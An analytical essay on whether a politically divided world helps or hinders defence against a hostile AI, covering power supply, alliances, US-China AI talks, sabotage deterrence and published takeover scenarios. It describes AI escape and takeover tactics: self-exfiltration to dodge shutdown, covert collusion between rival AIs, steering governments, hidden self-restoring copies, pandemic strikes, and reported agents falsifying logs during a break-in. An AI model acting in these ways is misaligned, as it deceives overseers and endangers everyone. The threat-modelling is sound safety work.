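A separate grid would supply electricity to a hostile AI's servers as well as to a hospital. One of the 2 MW units that Ukraine is building could run a hospital or, not counting cooling, about 200 servers with eight advanced chips each. A site with 10,000 chips would need about six of these units. Some AI companies already generate their own power, including xAI, which ran its first data centre in Memphis partly on gas turbines at the site.

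A grid operator can cut off a data centre in minutes, and the centre's backup diesel usually lasts only a day or two. A data centre with its own gas plant would keep running until somebody closed the pipeline, and one with solar panels and batteries would keep running until somebody went there to shut it down. If a hostile AI ran on data centres like these, defenders would lose their simplest way to turn it off. The AI would also have less reason to keep the public grid working, so it could more credibly threaten a blackout unless governments left its servers alone.

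However, an AI that captured the operator of a single grid could power its own data centres while cutting off army bases and ministries, and no engineer elsewhere could offer a separate supply. If the power supply had many owners, some would probably refuse the AI's orders. Private investors built nearly 60% of the small gas-fired capacity that Ukraine had by February 2026, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy. But any owner could also sell power to the AI, perhaps without knowing who had rented the servers.

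Hospitals have an advantage over a hostile AI here because they don't need to hide. To run 10,000 chips around the clock on solar power alone, an AI would need roughly 70 MW of panels, covering about 70 hectares, plus many batteries. Satellites could easily see that, and a gas plant of the right size would need a pipeline and a supplier, which would have records of the sales.

An AI protected by a haven's government wouldn't have to hide. Other states might try to bomb its power supply, but a haven with hundreds of small generators would be much harder to black out, as Russia has found with Ukraine.

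## Whether rival great powers would cooperate against an AI

Other states could cut off a haven's chips, fuel and spare parts only if its main suppliers took part. North Korea has survived United Nations sanctions since 2006 partly because China keeps trading with it. Both sides of the dispute about fragmentation are therefore guessing how rival governments would act. If the United States and China would quickly join forces against a hostile AI, a divided world could close most havens without a permanent global body. Otherwise, the AI could deal with them one at a time.

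### When states unite and when they don't

The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states usually ally against whichever power threatens them most, even if another power is stronger. In his theory, a state looks more threatening if it has more resources, is closer, is better able to attack and seems more aggressive. This explained why most rich countries sided with the United States in the Cold War although it was stronger than the Soviet Union. Walt studied Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979 and found that states allied against the threatening power (balancing) far more often than they sided with it (bandwagoning).

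A hostile AI would be close to everyone through the internet, but at first it would have few resources and would try to hide its abilities and intentions. Walt's theory therefore gives good reason to expect a coalition against an AI that has openly overrun a country, but much less reason if the AI has only rented some servers.

In a 2004 article, Randall Schweller, another political scientist, blamed domestic politics for "underbalancing", his term for states' frequent failure to respond to dangers they could have countered. Leaders may disagree about whether a threat exists or what to do about it, the leadership or society may be bitterly divided, or the government may fear being overthrown if it asks for sacrifices. His cases included Britain and France in the 1930s, when many French conservatives feared communism at least as much as they feared Hitler.

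American leaders now disagree about AI in much this way. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reports that in November 2026 President Trump called the technology "almost completely good", while Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wanted to ban artificial superintelligence. A hostile AI could easily make this existing division worse.

The longer historical record is also discouraging. In 2007 William Wohlforth and colleagues published eight case studies from international systems covering more than two thousand years, and found no general tendency towards a balance of power. In ancient China, for example, the kingdom of Qin conquered its six rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC. Qi, the farthest from Qin, stood aside while the other five fell, then surrendered almost without a fight. The historian Sima Qian wrote that Qi's chief minister had been taking gold from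 Qin.

### Doubts about who is attacking

Mikhail Gorbachev recalled that Ronald Reagan asked him in 1985 whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States. Gorbachev said it would, and Reagan promised the same. Rival powers would find it harder to unite against a hostile AI than against aliens, because the AI would probably come from an American or Chinese laboratory and might attack through servers in the other country. The victim would have to decide whether the attacker was an AI or the rival government.

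Human hackers already exploit this kind of doubt. Before the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, Russian military hackers disabled computers with malware that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, they falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. False information can also come from a government's own systems. War on the Rocks (2026), an online magazine about military strategy, reports that the United States and China came close to war that spring over false intelligence that an AI had produced.

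Suppose American investigators trace a major break-in to servers in China. They think there is a 10% chance that an escaped AI did it and a 90% chance that Chinese spies did. Beijing says it was an escaped AI. If Beijing would say this in 80% of cases where it was true, and as a cover story in 40% of cases where its spies were responsible, the chance that an AI did it rises only to 18% (0.08 ÷ 0.44).

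If Beijing also let American engineers examine the servers, its claim would be much more credible. If it would do this in half the cases where an AI was responsible and in 2% of the cases where its spies were, the estimated probability that an AI was responsible would rise from 10% to about 74%. An innocent government therefore needs some way to prove its innocence, but few governments want foreign engineers in their data centres.

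A government might also recognise that the AI is dangerous and still hope to profit from it. Schweller argued in 1994 that states often join a dangerous power for gain, which Walt's theory tends to leave out. Stalin made a pact with Hitler in August 1939, took eastern Poland and the Baltic states, and supplied Germany with grain and oil until the day Germany invaded. A state that suspected its rival of making a similar deal with a hostile AI would have a reason to make its own offer, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

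### Rivals who cooperated before

The alliance of 1941 to 1945 shows that bitter rivals can unite within days, but these rivals did so only after an attack had removed all doubt about the enemy. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and Winston Churchill, a lifelong opponent of communism, promised help that evening. The United States later sent the Soviet Union about $11 billion worth of supplies. Stalin had ignored many warnings of the invasion, including one from Churchill, whom he suspected of trying to drag him into the war. The allies also kept secrets from one another. The Americans and British hid their atomic bomb project from Stalin, though his spies found out about it.

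**Chinese Nationalists and Communists.** Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, but the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, gave priority to fighting the Communists. In December 1936 two of his own commanders kidnapped him to make him stop. The two parties formed a united front after Japan launched a full-scale invasion in 1937. They never trusted each other, and in January 1941 Nationalist troops destroyed the headquarters force of a Communist army, killing or capturing most of its roughly 9,000 soldiers. Chiang also kept large forces in the north-west to contain the Communists. Another senior Nationalist, Wang Jingwei, defected to Japan and led a puppet government. China wasn't conquered, but the civil war resumed in 1946.

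The united front between China's Nationalists and Communists against Japan might be the better guide to how rival powers would fight a hostile AI, because each side expected to fight the other afterwards and saved strength for it. Governments fighting an AI might likewise hold back their best cyber weapons, since using one shows a rival how it works.

The Soviet Union proposed in 1958 that the WHO should eradicate smallpox. An American, D. A. Henderson, led the intensified campaign from 1967, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The two superpowers were able to cooperate during the Vietnam War because neither had to trust the other much. Anyone could check whether a village still had smallpox, and the virus could not offer either side a reward for letting it survive. Even so, the Soviet military was developing smallpox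 as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in its biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. According to War on the Rocks, American leaders used it to prevent miscalculation during the Middle Eastern wars of 1967 and 1973. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended a related system of risk reduction centres to cover cyber crises, and in October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

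The 2016 warning shows a limit of such channels. A state can use them to tell a rival what it knows, but it can't use them to make the rival stop or to prove that the rival is lying. They work best when both sides want to avoid the same accident. War on the Rocks also notes that states can easily abandon voluntary arrangements of this kind. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

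### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng restarted the talks in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls the New York talks the first dialogue, meaning the first under the two countries' trade negotiations.

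Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, after which their governments published matching promises to hold another exchange no later than November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The American version uses "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the term doesn't mean the leaders discussed only AI far more intelligent than people.

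Neither text defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst interviewed by VOA, suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. He adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. But a hostile AI that multiplied without doing visible damage would stay below a threshold based on serious harm.

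In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the U.S.-China channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on television that both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA notes that this doesn't appear in any written statement released after the meeting. The Chinese foreign ministry's account says that AI should stay under human control but doesn't mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

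| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Military AI | No major operation without a person involved | Human control of AI in general |
| International rules | Trump opposes "globalist regulation" | The United Nations should have the central role |

The Chinese position on the United Nations comes from a September foreign ministry briefing, reported in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump's position is unclear. He rejected global rules in a speech in Shenzhen, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he said both leaders wanted regulations.

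Even if both governments kept the Shenzhen promise, it would do little to stop a hostile AI, which wouldn't seek human approval before attacking. The promise might help indirectly, because if every attack by either government required a human decision, a government could ask its rival who had ordered one. An attack that nobody had ordered would be a sign that something was wrong.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said that the Chinese and US governments had confirmed 27 November for their next AI dialogue. Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the meeting as due that month. Whether it took place is unconfirmed.

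An unrelated dispute could also end the talks. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks and several military ones after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. The AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. In late November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

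### Critics in both countries

American critics worry that China would use cooperation to catch up. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Washington accuses Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models. Trump says that regulation would help China overtake the United States, and Bessent considers the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The critics have a point about the September agreement, which contains no verification, so a government that slowed its own work because it trusted Chinese promises would be taking a real risk. Their argument is much weaker against an incident channel, which gives away little technology.

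Chinese critics see American talk of safety as a way to keep China behind. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development worldwide and cooperation with China, but he also wanted to keep restrictions on selling China advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's proposal would ask China to slow down while it was behind and to trust the country that was limiting its chip supply.

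Chinese strategists have also long argued that hotlines encourage American forces to take risks near China's coast, as a seat belt might encourage someone to drive faster. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline for AI incidents would be useful only if the other government answered it during a dispute.

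There is more agreement about the danger than these exchanges suggest. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. In March 2024 leading scientists from China and the West, including Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, signed a statement in Beijing saying that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted by ABC News, thinks a formal agreement may be nearly impossible but also unnecessary at this stage. She says the two leaders need only acknowledge the risks to both countries, which would give officials room to work.

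Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, is more pessimistic. According to VOA, he told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. That seems a fair reading of the record so far, but it is a judgement about peacetime, and June 1941 showed how quickly such limits can change once both sides are sure who their enemy is.

### Restraint by threat of sabotage

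Rivals might restrain each other without agreeing on much. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call their version of this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival states can deter one another from rushing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all thinking tasks. If a state lost control of such an AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it might become strong enough to dominate everyone else. A rival that feared either outcome could sabotage the project, starting with covert hacking that spoils the model's training and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. Because each side knows the other could do this, neither should dare to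 make an all-out attempt. They think the AI superpowers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want states to tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

The name imitates mutual assured destruction, but the two threats differ in timing. A nuclear power can wait for an attack before it retaliates, while sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so somebody must judge when a project has gone too far.

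Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that a rival's AI project will end in a disaster that does 100 units of harm. Sabotage would prevent the disaster with probability s, but would do 10 units of harm through retaliation and the risk of war. It is worthwhile if p × s × 100 is more than 10. If s is one half, the government should act once p passes 20%. If the rival moves its chips into bunkers and s falls to one tenth, sabotage is never worthwhile, and threatening it no longer deters the rival.

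This makes detection a serious problem. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but they can't show that engineers inside have found a much better way to train a model. Two intelligence agencies could study the same project and put p at 10% and 40%, and the decision to attack it would depend on which estimate a government accepted. More openness would narrow the gap, but it would also help spies and saboteurs.

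The other objection is that sabotage could escalate. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. When China was close to its first nuclear test in the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking its facilities and sounded out Moscow about it, but took no action, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. A strike on data centres in a country that already has nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that agreed steps of escalation would keep the first acts of sabotage small, though the victim would still have to recognise them as small.

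The most important objection to MAIM as a defence against a hostile AI is that it can't deter one that is already loose. The threat works on governments because they own expensive data centres and answer for what happens there. An AI scattered over rented machines in thirty countries has no comparable target and might willingly let two governments destroy each other's computers. The cyber weapons and target lists prepared for sabotage could still be useful if the AI was concentrated in a few known places and the host governments agreed to the strikes or were too weak to resist.

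Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects, would make it harder to tell who was attacking. If Washington and Beijing each expected sabotage from the other, each would be ready to blame the other for any strange failure in its own data centres, and a hostile AI could cause such failures on purpose. It might also forge evidence that one country's project was nearly finished, so that the other would attack the machines being used to hunt it.

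## How the speed and method of a takeover change the answer

People who disagree about political fragmentation often have different attacks in mind. The argument that fragmentation gives a hostile AI a haven applies to an AI that grows slowly under one government's protection. The argument that division protects humanity applies to an AI that has to defeat governments one after another. Neither argument applies to an AI that attacks every country on the same day, or to two AIs that work together while the governments they advise threaten each other.

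Published scenarios describe these attacks in more detail than the arguments do. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story that drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. It has one ending in which the leading American company races on and another in which it slows down. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since explained that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that their group, the AI Futures Project, now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040.

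A follow-up, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), fixes a flaw Kokotajlo admits in the slowdown ending, where the hostile AI gives in when people decide to shut it down. Both scenarios are fiction, so the events in them show only what people who have thought hard about AI found plausible.

### A strike on every country at once

In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. They spread quietly until almost everyone carries them, and the AI then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors, including sailors on submarines.

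Borders would be nearly useless against a pathogen that spread widely before anyone fell ill. New Zealand kept COVID-19 out because its government knew about the virus before many infected travellers had arrived, a warning no government would have here. Separate armies wouldn't help much either, since soldiers would catch the infection along with everyone else.

But the strike comes last in the story. By 2030 the AI has captured governments and the media, and it runs a robot economy that can do without people. An AI that struck without robots would kill the workers who keep its power stations running. An AI that wants to survive therefore seems unlikely to start by releasing a pathogen, and political division would matter mainly in the years before the release, while the AI was still gaining control.

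A worldwide cyberattack could come much earlier. It might spread through the software that countries share and stop payments and electricity within hours, but it would give the AI less control. Soldiers whose radios and vehicles still worked would keep obeying their own officers. Political division helps against such an attack only to the extent that countries' equipment differs.

Many governments could also make it harder for an AI to prepare in secret. Suppose it has to plant hidden access in every defence ministry before it strikes, and each ministry has an independent 10% chance of finding it. With a single world ministry, the AI has a 90% chance of staying hidden. With ten ministries, its chance of staying hidden in all of them is only 35% (0.9^10). The SolarWinds intrusion came to light this way when one victim, the security company FireEye, noticed something was wrong and alerted others.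 However, an AI that knew one ministry had found it might strike at once, and a ministry that kept its discovery secret would protect only itself.

Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the trading halts on stock exchanges. He would consider using them against a deliberate attack only in extreme cases, because a false alarm that shut down power and industry could harm billions of people.

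He also suggests building robots that stop working unless human-controlled infrastructure regularly renews their authorisation. If each country issued the authorisations for its own robots, an AI that captured one country couldn't keep the others' robots running. A single world authority would lack this protection unless it divided the job among several offices.

### Slow growth from a haven

The scenario in the AI Futures Project's follow-up fits the haven argument almost to the end. Its hostile AI, Agent-4, expects its American developer to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. Washington then orders the shutdown, and China stops running its copy soon afterwards, but by then Agent-4 has copied itself to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud companies around the world.

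On 5 November 2027 Agent-4 leaks its own weights onto every site it can reach. It then writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, claiming that the Americans shut it down because it refused to help them dominate the world. The United States threatens trade restrictions against any government that runs Agent-4, and offers to share 15% of American AI computing power among governments that let its inspectors look for Agent-4 in their data centres. All of America's closest allies quickly side with the United States, but over a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse inspections and begin using Agent-4. Some later let it choose targets for their missiles and drones.

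Even with all these hosts, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate only a 10% chance of a successful takeover, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. They can't wait for better odds because the United States has far more computing power and its own AI will soon overtake them. They settle for a deal in which humans keep the Earth and the two AIs get three-quarters of the rest of the universe.

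Division therefore gives Agent-4 its hosts and much of its chance of winning. It also helps explain why that chance is small, since Agent-4's hosts can't give orders to the United States, and neither AI has got into any country's nuclear command systems. Someone who believes the story could use it to support either side. The 10% is invented, though, and the writer says the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war. He chose the version where it holds partly because it was easier to work out.

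Kokotajlo thinks this sequence is a bit too fast and optimistic, although he says similar things often happen in his group's tabletop exercises. The treaty's timing supports his doubt. Within two months of the leak, governments in the story sign an agreement to switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power. The United States and Russia took nearly a year to negotiate the New START treaty of 2010, despite decades of practice at arms control.

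Slow growth gives governments time to respond, but they also have to sustain their response. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides pieces of itself on people's home devices, along with a small program that reads the news. When governments appear to be reconnecting their networks, the program reassembles the pieces and restarts the AI. If governments lifted restrictions before they had removed every copy, they would face the same threat again.

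An internet shutdown would affect each country differently, so two hundred governments would probably want to end it at different times. The first country to reconnect could then become a haven for the AI, even if its government was honest and competent and had obeyed every earlier request. A global authority could set one date for everyone, but it would have to resist pressure from every country to set that date early.

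### Capture of one leading state

In *AI 2027*, an AI captures the American government mostly by giving good advice. In October 2027, researchers at the leading company suspect that their best system is working against them, and someone leaks their memo to the press. A committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using the system, largely because a Chinese company is only two months behind. The system's successor then becomes the adviser that senior officials and generals rely on most. It rarely breaks rules, because people might still switch it off if it attempted an open coup.

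Rivalry between states makes this capture easier. Without the Chinese company, the people who wanted to pause would have had a stronger case. Later the AI persuades the American military to give it more power by describing terrifying weapons that China is building.

European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and join India, Israel, Russia and China in calling for a pause. Evidence from his own scientists frightens China's leader enough that he offers major concessions. Washington refuses because it thinks it is winning. The foreign governments are warned months before the AI is beyond human control, but they cannot make the United States act.

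If a global authority had controlled that AI, the 6–4 vote would have decided the matter for the whole world. A vote the other way could also have stopped the Chinese project. In a divided world, China at least kept its own government and its own AI after the American mistake, though how much that helped depends on the Chinese AI.

### Secret cooperation between rivals' AIs

The Chinese AI in *AI 2027* also has goals its makers didn't intend. It recognises what the American AI is doing because it would do the same, and the two agree to support each other against humans. Each tells its own government that the other country is arming. In 2029 they broker a peace treaty under which both countries replace their AIs with a new one that the two AIs designed together. Inspectors from both sides check that the old systems are gone. The new AI serves the goals of the two old ones, and a year later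 it releases the pathogen.

In the worst case for people who trust in division, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal with each other. The United States and China look like the two strongest independent decision centres in the world, but both now serve the same opponent, and each government's distrust of the other makes it obey its own AI more readily. The AIs wouldn't have needed a deal if the world had one government, but that world wouldn't obviously have been safer.

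AIs with different goals would have reasons to cheat each other as well as humans. The AI Futures Project expects each to cooperate only until it could seize power alone. Its Chinese and American AIs prevent this betrayal by merging their operations so closely that neither can do without the other. In *AI 2027*, the AIs rely on their jointly designed successor, so they must know how to give a new system exactly the goals they agreed on. Human developers can't reliably do this, and if the AIs couldn't either, a secret pact between them would be much less stable.

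There is little real evidence about whether an American and a Chinese model would conspire. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 worked together through a secret messaging board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But they all came from one company and were working on that company's tests, so their cooperation is weak evidence that models from rival countries would do the same.

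An honest AI could expose such a pact. When the two hostile AIs in the follow-up story propose their deal, they have to include a third, Elara-3, which reports the whole conversation to the White House. Elara-3 came from an American company that had competed with Agent-4's developer, so in this case the useful variety existed inside one country. The writer thinks having more leading companies raises both the chance that at least one builds a trustworthy AI and the chance that at least one builds a hostile AI, and he is unsure which effect matters more.

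Political division makes even good evidence less convincing. In the same story, Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other under American government supervision. The results are ambiguous, but the president decides that Agent-4 is probably hostile. Chinese experts lean towards the opposite conclusion from the same results, partly because their own AI is steering them and partly because they expect Americans to lie about an AI that won't serve American interests.

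### Losing influence without an attack

Kulveit and co-authors argue in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that an economy or a government could stop responding to people without any AI trying to seize power. In Chin and colleagues' summary, incentives could lead the economy, culture and states to each drift away from what people want. For example, a government that relies on income tax needs healthy, educated workers. If AI companies paid most of its revenue and machines did most of the policing, it would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted, even if nobody had planned this.

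Gruetzemacher calls a similar process "slow capture". Over years, institutions come to depend on AI, people lose the skills to do the work themselves, and oversight weakens. No single copy causes this, so deleting copies wouldn't restore human control.

Political fragmentation mostly makes a gradual takeover, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI, harder to prevent. A country that kept human judges, officers and managers would decide more slowly than its rivals and pay more for each decision, so its government would be under pressure to replace them with AI too. A global authority could set the same limits for everyone. But countries that moved at different speeds could learn from each other. If people could no longer question their own country's courts, they could at least compare them with courts abroad.

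This process can happen without a hostile AI, so it isn't a takeover as defined here. But it would look much the same from outside if a hostile AI were behaving helpfully until it had enough power.

| Method | Effect of political fragmentation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strike on every country within days | Helps a little, if equipment differs | More chances to notice preparations, almost no time to respond |
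| Slow growth from a haven | Helps the AI survive, makes winning harder | Some governments shelter it, others stay out of its control |
| Capture of one leading state | Makes capture easier and its spread slower | Rivalry discourages caution, but foreign armies don't obey the captured state |
| Secret pact between rivals' AIs | Removes most of the protection | The apparent rivals are no longer independent |
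| Gradual loss of influence | Mostly harmful | Competition punishes countries that hold back |

The effects in the table are judgements, and a reader who thinks governments would cooperate quickly could reasonably conclude that division helps in the haven case.

### Whether the warning arrives first

Where an AI attacks governments one after another, the outcome depends on a race between the attack and the news of it. Someone has to notice the first attack, which takes N days. The warning then takes W days to reach other governments, and they take R days to respond. Separate governments can protect one another only if

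N + W + R < T

where T is the number of days the AI needs to reach the next decision centre. If it attacks all of them at once, T is zero and no warning can arrive in time.

Two incidents from 2026 give figures for part of this delay. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face stopped them two days after detecting the attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had informed law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible.

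OpenAI didn't know who was responsible either, and took nine days from the start of the attack to work out that its own agents were. Willison (2026), a software developer, reports in the post *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the attack's effects. On 19 July OpenAI began investigating a break-in on its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and keys, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two incidents were the same. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July.

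In the other incident, an OpenAI agent reportedly opened files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, and the government didn't hear about it until 10 September, 84 days later. These dates don't show how long OpenAI took to notice and how long it then spent deciding what to say.

The Hugging Face case gives some support to the argument for division, because Hugging Face noticed the attack about a week before the developer, OpenAI, did. It could also protect itself without knowing who the attacker was. But only OpenAI could shut down the agents. If OpenAI had been in a rival country, Hugging Face would have needed that country's help, or at least an honest answer.

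Neither incident shows how fast governments would warn each other about a hostile AI. The agents weren't trying to take over anything, and OpenAI had good relations with Hugging Face and records of what its own systems had done. A hostile AI would probably work harder to stay hidden, which would lengthen the delay. An attack that blacked out a city, however, would get attention within minutes. The delays were also partly avoidable. OpenAI (2026) says that safeguards already in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. METR and Redwood Research, the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face incident, examined only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune, so the account of the following week comes mainly from the companies involved.

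Suppose an AI captures the first of ten governments on day 0 and another at regular intervals until the remaining governments respond to a warning. The middle row adds two weeks to the nine days because most rich democracies took about that long to adopt the same COVID-19 measures in March 2020.

| Total delay | Captured if the AI needs 2 days each | Captured if it needs 30 days each |
|---|---|---|
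| 9 days | 5 | 1 |
| 23 days | 10 | 1 |
| 84 days | 10 | 3 |

If the AI needs a month to take over each government, even the longest of these delays leaves seven governments free, but if it needs only two days, a delay of 23 days is as bad as no warning. The AI could also infiltrate all ten before doing anything visible, so the delay should be counted from the first break-in, which may come long before anyone could recognize it as an attack.

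Governments could save time by agreeing in advance on what they must do when warned. Gruetzemacher suggests prearranged plans for shutting systems down in several countries at once and for cutting links between them, though he is writing about accidents. If such a plan reduced the two weeks of deliberation to one day, the total delay would fall from 23 days to 10, and five of the ten governments would escape the fast attacker. But an AI that could forge a convincing warning could use the same plan to shut down five governments' networks in a day.
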